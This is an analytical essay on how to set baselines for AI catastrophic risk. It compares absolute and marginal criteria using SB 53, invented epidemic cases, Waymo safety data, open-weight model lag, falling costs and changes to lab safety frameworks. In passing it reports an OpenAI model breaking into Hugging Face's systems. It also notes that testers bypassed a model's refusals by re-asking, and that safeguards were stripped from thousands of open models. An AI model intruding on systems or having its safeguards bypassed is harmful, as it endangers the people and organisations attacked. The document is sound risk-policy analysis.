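California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply. Broadly, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information a model provides if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

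Those last words set a non-AI baseline. A developer can point to a textbook or a website that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. If every leading model could explain a dangerous procedure that appeared nowhere else in public, no developer could use the exclusion, whereas Meta's test would let each developer cite the others' models.

The baseline changes over time. Information that was secret in 2023 but appeared on a public website in 2026 would now fall within the exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion also covers dangerous instructions that someone got from a model and posted online. The website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, in which case AI output would gradually enter a baseline that was meant to leave it out.

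The exclusion also covers only information. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph provides help that may not exist in similar form anywhere else. The same could be true of a plan assembled from a hundred scattered papers, depending on how a court reads "substantially similar". The exclusion is narrower than the exemption a company gets by comparing its model with all existing tools. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, so a company may still use a post-AI baseline for its own capability thresholds.

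### Whether the baseline should move

The Frontier Model Forum calls the main danger of a moving baseline "risk creep", in which several models might each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. An irresponsible developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Ziosi and colleagues call the unnoticed rise in total risk a "boiling frog" problem, and warn that inconsistent baselines could create a false sense of safety. They cite Chen and Alaga for the first point and the Forum for the absence of a shared baseline, so the three sources largely make one argument. Its arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish how fast total risk is rising.

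The best reply is that a fixed old baseline attributes to a model harm that would occur without it. In the table, the new model has an uplift of 7 points over the internet, but novices who can't get it will use the competitor's model and succeed just as often, so withholding the new model prevents no harm. If ten companies have equivalent models, a pre-AI baseline attributes 7 points to each, or 70 in total, although the success rate has risen by only 7. The Forum also objects on commercial grounds that developers who keep to a fixed standard could fall behind less careful rivals, and may be unable to sustain the standard without an industry-wide or international agreement.

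Like the general case for the marginal criterion, this reply suits a single company better than a regulator, because a regulator who can restrict all ten models at once controls the whole 7 points. The crucial word in Anthropic's definition is "unavoidably". A rival's model may be an unavoidable risk for Anthropic, but a government could require the rival to add safeguards or withdraw the model. Only an open-weight model that people have already downloaded is close to unavoidable for both Anthropic and a government.

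As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them with that baseline. This would discourage companies from undercutting one another on safety. But it would also assume that the present level of safety is good enough, and people can check that assumption by using a pre-AI baseline.

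## Cases where the two criteria give different verdicts

Four invented cases show how the verdicts can differ. All involve the same harm, an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. The absolute criterion limits ecosystem risk to 1 in 10,000 per year, or 100 in a million. The marginal criterion lets each system add at most 1 in 100,000 per year, or 10 in a million. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of this epidemic equals one expected death per year, so each figure in the table is also the number of expected deaths per year.

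In case A, a new model comes out when almost nothing else could help anyone cause such an epidemic. In case B, many other sources of the risk already exist, and the new model adds little. In case C, new software for screening synthetic DNA orders replaces an older program and misses fewer dangerous sequences. In case D, the model from case A comes out just after a nearly identical rival.

| Case | Baseline (per million per year) | Added risk | Total afterwards | Absolute criterion (total at most 100) | Marginal criterion (addition at most 10) |
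|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | 51 | Passes | Fails |
| B | 3,000 | 5 | 3,005 | Fails | Passes |
| C | 1,000 | −400 | 600 | Fails | Passes |
| D, post-AI baseline | 51 | 2 | 53 | Passes | Passes |
| D, pre-AI baseline | 1 | 50 | 53 | Passes | Fails |

The last row doesn't add up because a pre-AI baseline leaves out the rival model, which still contributes to the total.

### A large addition to a small risk, and a small addition to a large one

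In case A, the absolute criterion seems to give the right verdict. If people have agreed to tolerate a risk of 100 in a million in return for what AI offers, then a risk of 51 in a million is acceptable, and refusing the model would give up its benefits for more safety than people required.

A defender of the marginal criterion would answer that one developer has used up 50 of the 99 units that were left. A second developer with an equally risky but unrelated model would bring the total to 101, and the regulator would have to refuse that model only because it came later. The total would also reach 101 if the true addition were twice the estimate, and uplift trials are seldom precise enough to rule out an error of that size. These are good reasons to check the estimate before release and to think about who gets the remaining allowance, but they are weaker reasons to refuse a model that is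 within the limit.

In case B the marginal verdict seems right, at least for this one model. Refusing the model would lower the total from 3,005 to 3,000 expected deaths a year, or by less than 0.2%. The absolute criterion also gives an odd result across the two cases, because it accepts a model that adds 50 expected deaths a year and rejects one that adds 5.

A defender of the absolute criterion would say that the limit is not meant to rank releases. The total is thirty times what people agreed to tolerate, and a regulator can stop new additions immediately, while reducing the existing sources takes longer. Refusal also gives developers a reason to help reduce the total, for example by paying for better DNA screening, and it prevents the next developer from making the same argument about another 5. This defence is more convincing if most of the 3,000 comes from other AI companies, because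 a freeze then puts pressure on the people who can reduce it, than if most comes from state weapons programmes, which would feel no pressure from the refusal of an AI model.

### A replacement that is better but still too dangerous

Case C is the easiest to decide. The new screening software reduces expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 600, and rejecting it because 600 is too many would keep the old program and the 400 additional deaths. A defender of the absolute criterion can reply that 600 is still six times the limit and that approval may remove the pressure to build something better, but this is a reason to approve the software with a deadline for improving it.

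Driverless cars are a real example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, regardless of fault. By this comparison, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the approximately 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

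The human figure for injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be roughly 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reports a similar result for an earlier period. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, because it used mileage data that the company supplies voluntarily. The reduction in all crashes serious enough to report to the police was smaller, at 68% overall and 35% in San Francisco.

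Such cars could still fail an absolute limit. Human driving kills more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement by the association of state highway safety offices. Minimum endogenous mortality, the German rule described earlier, allows a new transport system to cause at most one death per 100,000 people per year, or about 3,400 deaths a year in a country of about 340 million people.

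Suppose driverless cars replaced all human driving and reduced deaths by 82%, the same reduction Waymo's cars achieved in injury crashes. They would save about 29,500 lives a year but still kill about 6,500 people, nearly twice what the German rule allows. A regulator who applied the rule literally would have to forbid them and accept 36,000 deaths instead. With a 95% reduction, the cars would kill about 1,800 people a year and pass. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show which reduction is closer for deaths alone.

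Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), defends the marginal criterion, arguing that the standard must be "progress, not perfection". Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the effects of deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers now or waiting years for much safer ones. The study found that deploying early could prevent more harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a study of automated driving regulation, found that a UN regulation and an EU regulation also use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk.

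### Why regulators still intervened

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Three had entered a closed section of Route 101 the week before, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions. A Waymo spokesperson said the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

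Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. The 82% figure therefore can't show whether its freeway service was safer than human driving, so the regulator was not overruling a favourable comparison for freeways.

Waymo's school bus incidents are a better test because they happened on ordinary streets. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a single media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no crashes or injuries. Waymo changed its software in November, and in December its Safety Board decided on a formal recall. The board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), but that comparison, whatever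 it showed, did not lead the board to decide against a recall.

The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin in January 2026 while children were boarding. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and most of the incidents reported to it came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

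NHTSA's rule is absolute in one respect, since a good overall crash record doesn't excuse a dangerous behaviour. But the rule doesn't limit total risk. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the agency looks for violations of its standards and for specific defects it can associate with a pattern of losses. Historically, it has not considered whether a vehicle reduces risk on balance.

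There is a good case for such a rule even when the cars are much safer on average. A company that can build a car with 82% fewer injury crashes can probably make it stop for school buses too, so the regulator needn't choose between the faulty car and human drivers. An average can also hide who bears the risk. A robotaxi might protect its passengers well but endanger road workers, who get nothing from the ride. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer, and give it as one reason why being safer than a human driver overall isn't enough.

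A defender of the marginal criterion would reply that taking the cars off the road during repairs also adds risk, because people will drive many of those trips themselves. On surface streets, where the cars have a large measured safety advantage, a long ban could easily lead to more injuries than the fault would. This supports requiring the company to repair the fault while the cars keep running, which is roughly what happened with the school buses. The argument is weaker for freeways, where no one has yet measured the cars' advantage.

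Waymo's release process uses both approaches. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates compared with a human benchmark and compliance with the rules of the road. The paper calls it a false choice to pick between overall statistics and acceptable behaviour in single events. But it gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how bad a car's behaviour around school buses would have to be before Waymo held back a release.

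Case C also assumes that the new system replaces the old one. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis may attract passengers from public transport, which is far safer than human driving. At Waymo's reported rates, its cars reduce total injury crashes only if at least 18% of their miles replace miles that a person would have driven (0.67 divided by 3.77). If every passenger would otherwise have taken a train, even the first mile would add risk, so Waymo's claim that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased can't be right in general.

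### When other sources make an addition smaller

Whether one thing replaces another also decides case D. The new model would add 50 in a million on its own but adds only 2 once its rival is available. To see where the other 48 went, treat the epidemic as something that either happens in a given year or doesn't. Let $p$ be the system's standalone risk, and let $c$ be the chance that another source would cause the epidemic anyway in a year when this system would. The added risk is then

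$$\Delta = p\,(1-c)$$

If the sources are independent, $c$ is simply the baseline risk $q$, and the formula becomes

$$\Delta = p\,(1-q)$$

When $q$ is small, the addition is almost the same as the standalone risk. Even in case B, where the baseline is thirty times the limit, $q$ is only 0.003, so the addition is 0.3% smaller than the standalone risk. It would be half the standalone risk only if the other sources had a 50% chance of causing the epidemic in any given year.

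Two laboratories that store dangerous viruses are an example of independent sources of risk. If each has a 1% chance per year of a leak that starts an epidemic, the second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Its director can't use the other laboratory's equal carelessness to argue that the added risk is small. If the assessor counts expected deaths and each leak would cause a separate epidemic, the second laboratory adds as many expected deaths as it would if it were the only one.

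Misuse can be very different, because the same attacker may be able to use either of two tools. In case D, $c$ is 96%, so nearly everyone who would succeed with the new model would also succeed with the rival. The remaining 4% might be people who can't afford the rival or can't get past its safeguards. Substitution makes $c$ large without making $q$ large, so the reduction is large even though the baseline is only 51 in a million. If the two models were independent sources, the second would add almost the full 50, bringing the total to 101 instead of 53, and the pair would fail the absolute criterion as well.

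A shared cause can have a similar effect on accidents. Suppose two companies train their systems with the same method, which has a 1% chance of producing a hidden flaw, and each system has a 90% chance of causing the harm if it has the flaw. Each system's standalone risk is 0.9%, but the second adds only 0.09 percentage points to the total risk, because the two mostly fail together. The formula doesn't cover models that are more dangerous in combination, where a model can add more than $p$.

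A developer that claims its model adds little risk because similar models exist has to show that $c$ is large, not just that other sources exist. For misuse, evidence about what people would do without the model could support this claim.

The post-AI baseline gives the right verdict in case D if the rival's weights are public, since refusing the new model would then prevent only 2 expected deaths a year. It does not if a regulator could still withdraw the rival. Withdrawing either model alone would lower the total by only about 2, because its users would switch to the other, but withdrawing both would lower it by 52. A regulator who examines one model at a time would therefore never find a good reason to withdraw either.

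A defender of the pre-AI baseline would add that the verdict under the post-AI baseline depends on which developer releases first. If both developers had applied before either model was released, both would have failed the marginal criterion. The second developer passes only because the first released its model anyway. A defender of the post-AI baseline can accept that this is unfair but still say that refusing the second model won't undo the first release.

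### Three developers racing to build superintelligence

The addition can also be much smaller than the standalone risk when the harm is nearly certain anyway. Suppose several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and each has an independent 80% chance of getting there. Whoever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made the system safe. If it is safe, it prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one, and if it isn't, it kills everyone. With $n$ developers, the chance of catastrophe is

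$$R_n = 0.9\,(1-0.2^n)$$

The risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, which is 96% less than the 72 points it would add on its own. The reduction is the same as in case D, but here it comes from the high chance that at least one of the other two developers succeeds.

The third developer is still unacceptable under the marginal criterion. It adds 2.88 percentage points of risk, which is small compared with the total but 2,880 times the limit in the table, and that limit is for a catastrophe that kills a million people rather than everyone. Any of the three companies can also call itself the third, because the risk would fall by the same 2.88 points if any one of them left. The three individual reductions add up to 8.64 points, but stopping all three companies would remove all 89.28.

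The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **Independent chances of success.** If one scientific obstacle decides whether everyone succeeds or nobody does, the risk is 72% with any number of developers, and the third adds nothing.
- **The first system settles everything.** If a safe system couldn't stop later dangerous ones, and each developer had an independent 72% chance of causing the catastrophe, three developers would give a risk of 97.8% and the third would add 5.6 points.
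- **No effect of competition.** If a third competitor made everyone hurry, and the chance of a safe system fell from 10% to 7%, the total would be 92.3% and the third would add 5.9 points.
- **Equally careful developers.** If each developer is equally likely to be first, a third with more than about a 19% chance of making its system safe would lower the total by joining. With a 30% chance, it would bring the risk down from 86.4% to 82.7%.

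The last assumption matters most to a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals. Such a company should join the race under the marginal criterion, because it sometimes finishes before a less careful rival. Under any absolute criterion that people would plausibly accept, no company should race. The company may be right to join if nobody can stop the other two, but a government that could stop all three would be choosing between a risk of 82.7% and a risk of zero.

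## How the baseline rises as AI capabilities spread

Under a post-AI baseline, each accepted model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The baseline can therefore rise a long way even if everyone follows the rule and measures everything correctly.

### A year of accepted releases

Take the engineered epidemic from the four cases, with the same yearly limits of 0.0001 (100 in a million) on the total and 0.00001 (10 in a million) on each addition. The risk starts at 10 in a million. Five developers each release three models a year at even intervals, and each model adds 0.000008, or 8 in a million. After $n$ releases the total, in millionths, is

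$$R_n = 10 + 8n$$

| Release | Month | Total afterwards | Added to the moving baseline (limit 10) | Distance from the start (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 18 | 8, passes | 8, passes |
| 2 | 1.6 | 26 | 8, passes | 16, fails |
| 11 | 8.8 | 98 | 8, passes | 88, fails |
| 12 | 9.6 | 106 | 8, passes | 96, fails |
| 15 | 12.0 | 130 | 8, passes | 120, fails |

The twelfth release takes the total over the limit in less than ten months. All twelve releases have met the marginal criterion, and the thirteenth will meet it as easily as the first did.

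The last column uses a fixed baseline and attributes the whole increase since the start to each model. The second release therefore fails, and the total stays at 18 if the regulator enforces the rule. This amounts to an absolute criterion, because a total that may rise by at most 10 from a fixed baseline of 10 may not exceed 20.

In practice, a company with a fixed baseline usually tests only its own model against old tools. This measures the full increase in risk over the baseline if the model can do everything its predecessors could, which is often roughly true for misuse. But it underestimates the increase when each model adds a separate risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, where a second such model could double the probability. A test of either model alone would still show 1%, however many others were running.

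The ten months are not a forecast. If most of the fifteen models were near-copies of one another, the misuse risk would barely rise after the first few. The total could also rise faster than the developers think. If each model added 16 in a million instead of the measured 8, the sixth release, in the fifth month, would push the total over the limit.

### Smaller steps and more developers

The marginal criterion limits how much risk each release can add, but not the number of releases. A model that would add a risk of 40 in a million fails by a wide margin. If the developer instead releases five successive versions that each add 8 in a million, all five pass, and the world ends up with the same model and the same added risk.

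A developer can raise the baseline in small steps without meaning to. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on it in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026. Four other versions came out in between, and no step was larger than about 4 points. The uncertainty range for one of them, GPT-5.4, runs from 153.4 to 164.0, which includes the scores of both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure danger, and companies have commercial reasons to release often. But anyone who compared each version only with the one before it could easily have found no clear improvement at several steps, even though the total rise was substantial.

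Uplift trials have the same weakness. In the earlier example, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% took about 435 people per group. If the same rise comes in five equal steps, the first step is from 5% to 6%, and detecting it takes about 8,100 people per group. Smaller steps are therefore harder to detect as well as easier to permit, and no developer has run a trial anywhere near the size needed to detect this one.

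The number of developers matters because the criterion gives each of them the same allowance. If $N$ developers each make $k$ releases a year and each release adds $a$, total risk rises by $Nka$ a year. In the example, that is $5 \times 3 \times 8 = 120$ in a million. With ten developers it would be 240, and the total would cross the limit in the fifth month. Each company that enters the market therefore increases the total risk to the public that the rule allows, even if the rule looks strict to each company.

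One remedy is to limit the rate of increase instead of the size of each step. If each developer may add at most 10 in a million per year, in as many releases as it likes, it gains nothing by splitting a model into smaller steps. The number of developers still matters, because five could add 50 in a million per year and reach the total limit in less than two years. Giving the whole industry one allowance of 10 in a million per year would extend this to nine years, but someone would have to divide the allowance among competing companies.

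A rate limit also has to count increases that are too small to measure one by one. The simplest way to do this is to compare each developer's best current model with its best model from a year earlier, because a year's progress is easier to detect than a month's. This would work better than testing each version against the last, but it would only slow the drift, because a steady yearly increase eventually passes any fixed total.

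### How quickly open models catch up

A baseline can also rise when an existing capability reaches more people, or reaches them without safeguards. This happens when an open-weight model catches up with the closed models that companies offer only through their own services.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. The stronger open model, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On those networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar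 comparisons, some of hacking and some of general capability.

| Source | Capability | Open models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Up to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
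| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures put the lag at roughly three months to most of a year, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag had narrowed, while Epoch AI's general measure of it grew slightly. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure may be the better guide to the lag in dangerous skills that nobody was training for.

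The lag may also grow when closed models improve suddenly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, AISI had measured some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

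If open models trail closed ones by a constant lag, they improve at the same rate, so the lag doesn't slow the baseline's rise. The baseline rises faster if the lag shrinks. If the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 over a year (the midpoints of AISI's two ranges), open models would make about 14.5 months of closed-model progress in that year.

If a developer compares its closed model with the best open model, the closed model may add too much risk in January but almost none by September, simply because open models have improved. Waiting has some value, since it gives defenders those months to prepare, but the model's users can do as much harm with it in September as they could have in January.

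### Falling cost

Cost determines how many people can use a capability and how often. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months.

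The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, the baseline rises fastest when a danger is new and regulators have had the least time to study it.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Even at 5-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $400 in two years, which many private individuals could afford. At 13-fold a year, it would cost about $60.

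*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of cheaper computation. The access effect gives more people an existing capability, and the performance effect lets the same budget buy a better model. The biggest spenders gain most from the performance effect, so they tend to discover dangerous capabilities first. The access effect then spreads those capabilities to others. A regulator who watches only the largest developers may therefore detect a dangerous capability early but miss its spread.

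In the uplift calculation, lower cost mainly raises the number of attempts, $N$, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for 800 such tasks with Opus and more than 35,000 with DeepSeek. Lower prices matter less in biology, where the price of a chatbot is a small obstacle for a novice who also needs a laboratory and restricted materials.

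The hardware is also getting easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need to rent computing power from a company that could refuse suspicious customers.

### Distillation and theft

Open models may have caught up partly through distillation from closed models, in which developers train a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. The lag figures record only when open models caught up, so they can't show how much distillation contributed.

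Distillation complicates the marginal criterion because a release may help raise the baseline used to judge later releases. Suppose a company releases a closed model with good safeguards, and a rival uses its answers to train an open one. Six months later, the company can cite the open model as evidence that its next release adds little risk. A full estimate of the first model's added risk would include its contribution to the open model, but an uplift trial run before release does not measure that.

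Theft would remove the lag altogether for the stolen model. The programmer antirez, creator of the Redis database, argues that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data and that one insider with the wrong goals could leak it. He concludes that open models are the mildest of the risks from AI, since closed ones may end up public anyway. Such a leak is plausible, but there is little public evidence on how often leaks happen. After a leak, the developer could even cite its own stolen model as evidence that a new release adds no risk.

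### Why the risk rarely comes back down

Once a model's weights are published, withdrawing the model cannot reverse any rise in risk from its release, because anyone may have copied them. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and run the copies where no developer can monitor them. Casper reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that people have stripped the safeguards from about 7,000 open models, and that current defences against this fail after a few dozen steps of further training. Safeguards may have little effect even when nobody removes them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

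Closed models can be withdrawn, but their users resist. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they were back by 1 July, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted in October. During the ban, Saxe argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that security engineers need the widest possible access to frontier models to build good defences. His argument becomes stronger the longer people have used a model, because they will have built their defences around it. Withdrawing the model then adds some risk that a regulator would have avoided by refusing it at the start.

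Safety rules can loosen in the same one-way fashion. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes a company that had promised not to release any model at its "high" risk level. The revised rule allows release once the company's mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate" or lower. The company disclosed the change, and the new rule is no laxer if the mitigations work, but the company itself now judges whether they do. If it went back to the old promise, it would lose sales to rivals, and some rivals' policies let them relax their safeguards in response to a competitor relaxing its own.

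A rule can even be designed to loosen as the baseline rises. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the scrutiny of an open model on how its capabilities compare with those of the most advanced closed models. An open model beyond that frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. As the frontier advances, the same capability would move from the strictest requirements to the lightest without becoming any less dangerous.

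The proposal makes sense where people can already get the capability easily elsewhere, which the framework recommends checking. Comparing a model with the closed frontier is a poor substitute for that check, because companies can monitor closed models and ban users who abuse them. If every leading model can help with a weapon but refuses to, an open model well behind them may still be the first to provide that help without refusing. Distance from the best existing open model would be a better measure, although that baseline would also rise over time.

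### When defences lower the baseline

The risk from a fixed capability can also fall. A model that can exploit only last year's software flaws is nearly useless against computers that have the fixes. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar case about AI takeover, arguing that if companies learn to keep closed models safe, they will have about six months to warn everyone and prepare for dangerous open ones, and that defence should have the advantage afterwards.

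The spread of AI capabilities raises the risk of attack, but there is some evidence that wider access also helps defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, closed models had failed at the job because their guardrails interfered.

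But Hugging Face is a technology company with unusually capable staff. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, objects that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Publishing a software fix can also help attackers until users install it, so the benefit depends on how quickly people update. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. None of this evidence shows whether the total risk from hacking has risen or fallen. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that defences may not be enough against harms that one person could cause alone.

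Suppose that better screening of DNA orders cuts the yearly risk of the engineered epidemic from 80 in a million to 30. The limit on total risk now leaves room for another 70 in a million instead of 20, so developers can release models that the regulator would have refused before. This gives them a reason to pay for screening, but it also lets them add back all the risk that screening removed. The marginal criterion with a moving baseline still allows 10 per release, and seven releases that add 8 each would bring the total back up to 86. A test against the tools of 2023 may miss the improvement if it measures only how well people write plans or handle samples. It could then block a model whose expected harm has fallen well below the limit.

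The effect of a lower baseline on a new model's added risk depends on why the baseline fell. Screening that stops five-eighths of attacks, whatever tool the attacker used, reduces the new model's added risk by the same proportion. A model that would have added 20 in a million now adds 7.5, which is low enough to pass. Withdrawing a rival model instead raises the new model's added risk, in case D from 2 in a million to 50. A regulator who withdraws one model should therefore reassess the others, which is possible for closed models but too late for open ones.

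Steady improvement in defences can also stop the drift. If releases add risk at a rate $g$ per year and defences remove it at a rate $d$ in proportion to what is there, the total changes by

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = g - dR$$

and settles at $g/d$. The five developers in the example add 120 in a million per year. To hold the total at 100, defences would need $d = 1.2$, which means eliminating about 70% of the existing risk every year. With an industry-wide allowance of 10 a year, eliminating about 10% every year would be enough. A limit on the rate is most useful in this situation, because it can keep additions to a pace that defenders are able to match.

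## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

When a rival offers the same dangerous capability with weaker protection, a company may conclude that its own safeguards no longer achieve much, because anyone it turns away can use the rival's model. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon mainly made this comparison when assessing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and described how a rival's weaker safeguards could affect their own.

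### From an emergency exception to a general clause

Such exceptions are as old as the frameworks. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked on the original proposal for these policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR's first post about them already suggested an escape clause. It would let a careful developer keep building more powerful models if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else to prevent those risks. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

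Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrower exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with the authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic greatly broadened this provision. Anthropic could now lower its own required safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. The competitor no longer had to be a bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. The company also replaced its promise to consult governments first with promises to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the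 US government for regulation.

OpenAI added its own clause, with more conditions, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

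In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, under which it may lower the recommended security level for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The company also argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

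### Version 3 and the collective-action argument

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Some of the most demanding requirements, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

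Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if its competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if its competitors do too, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

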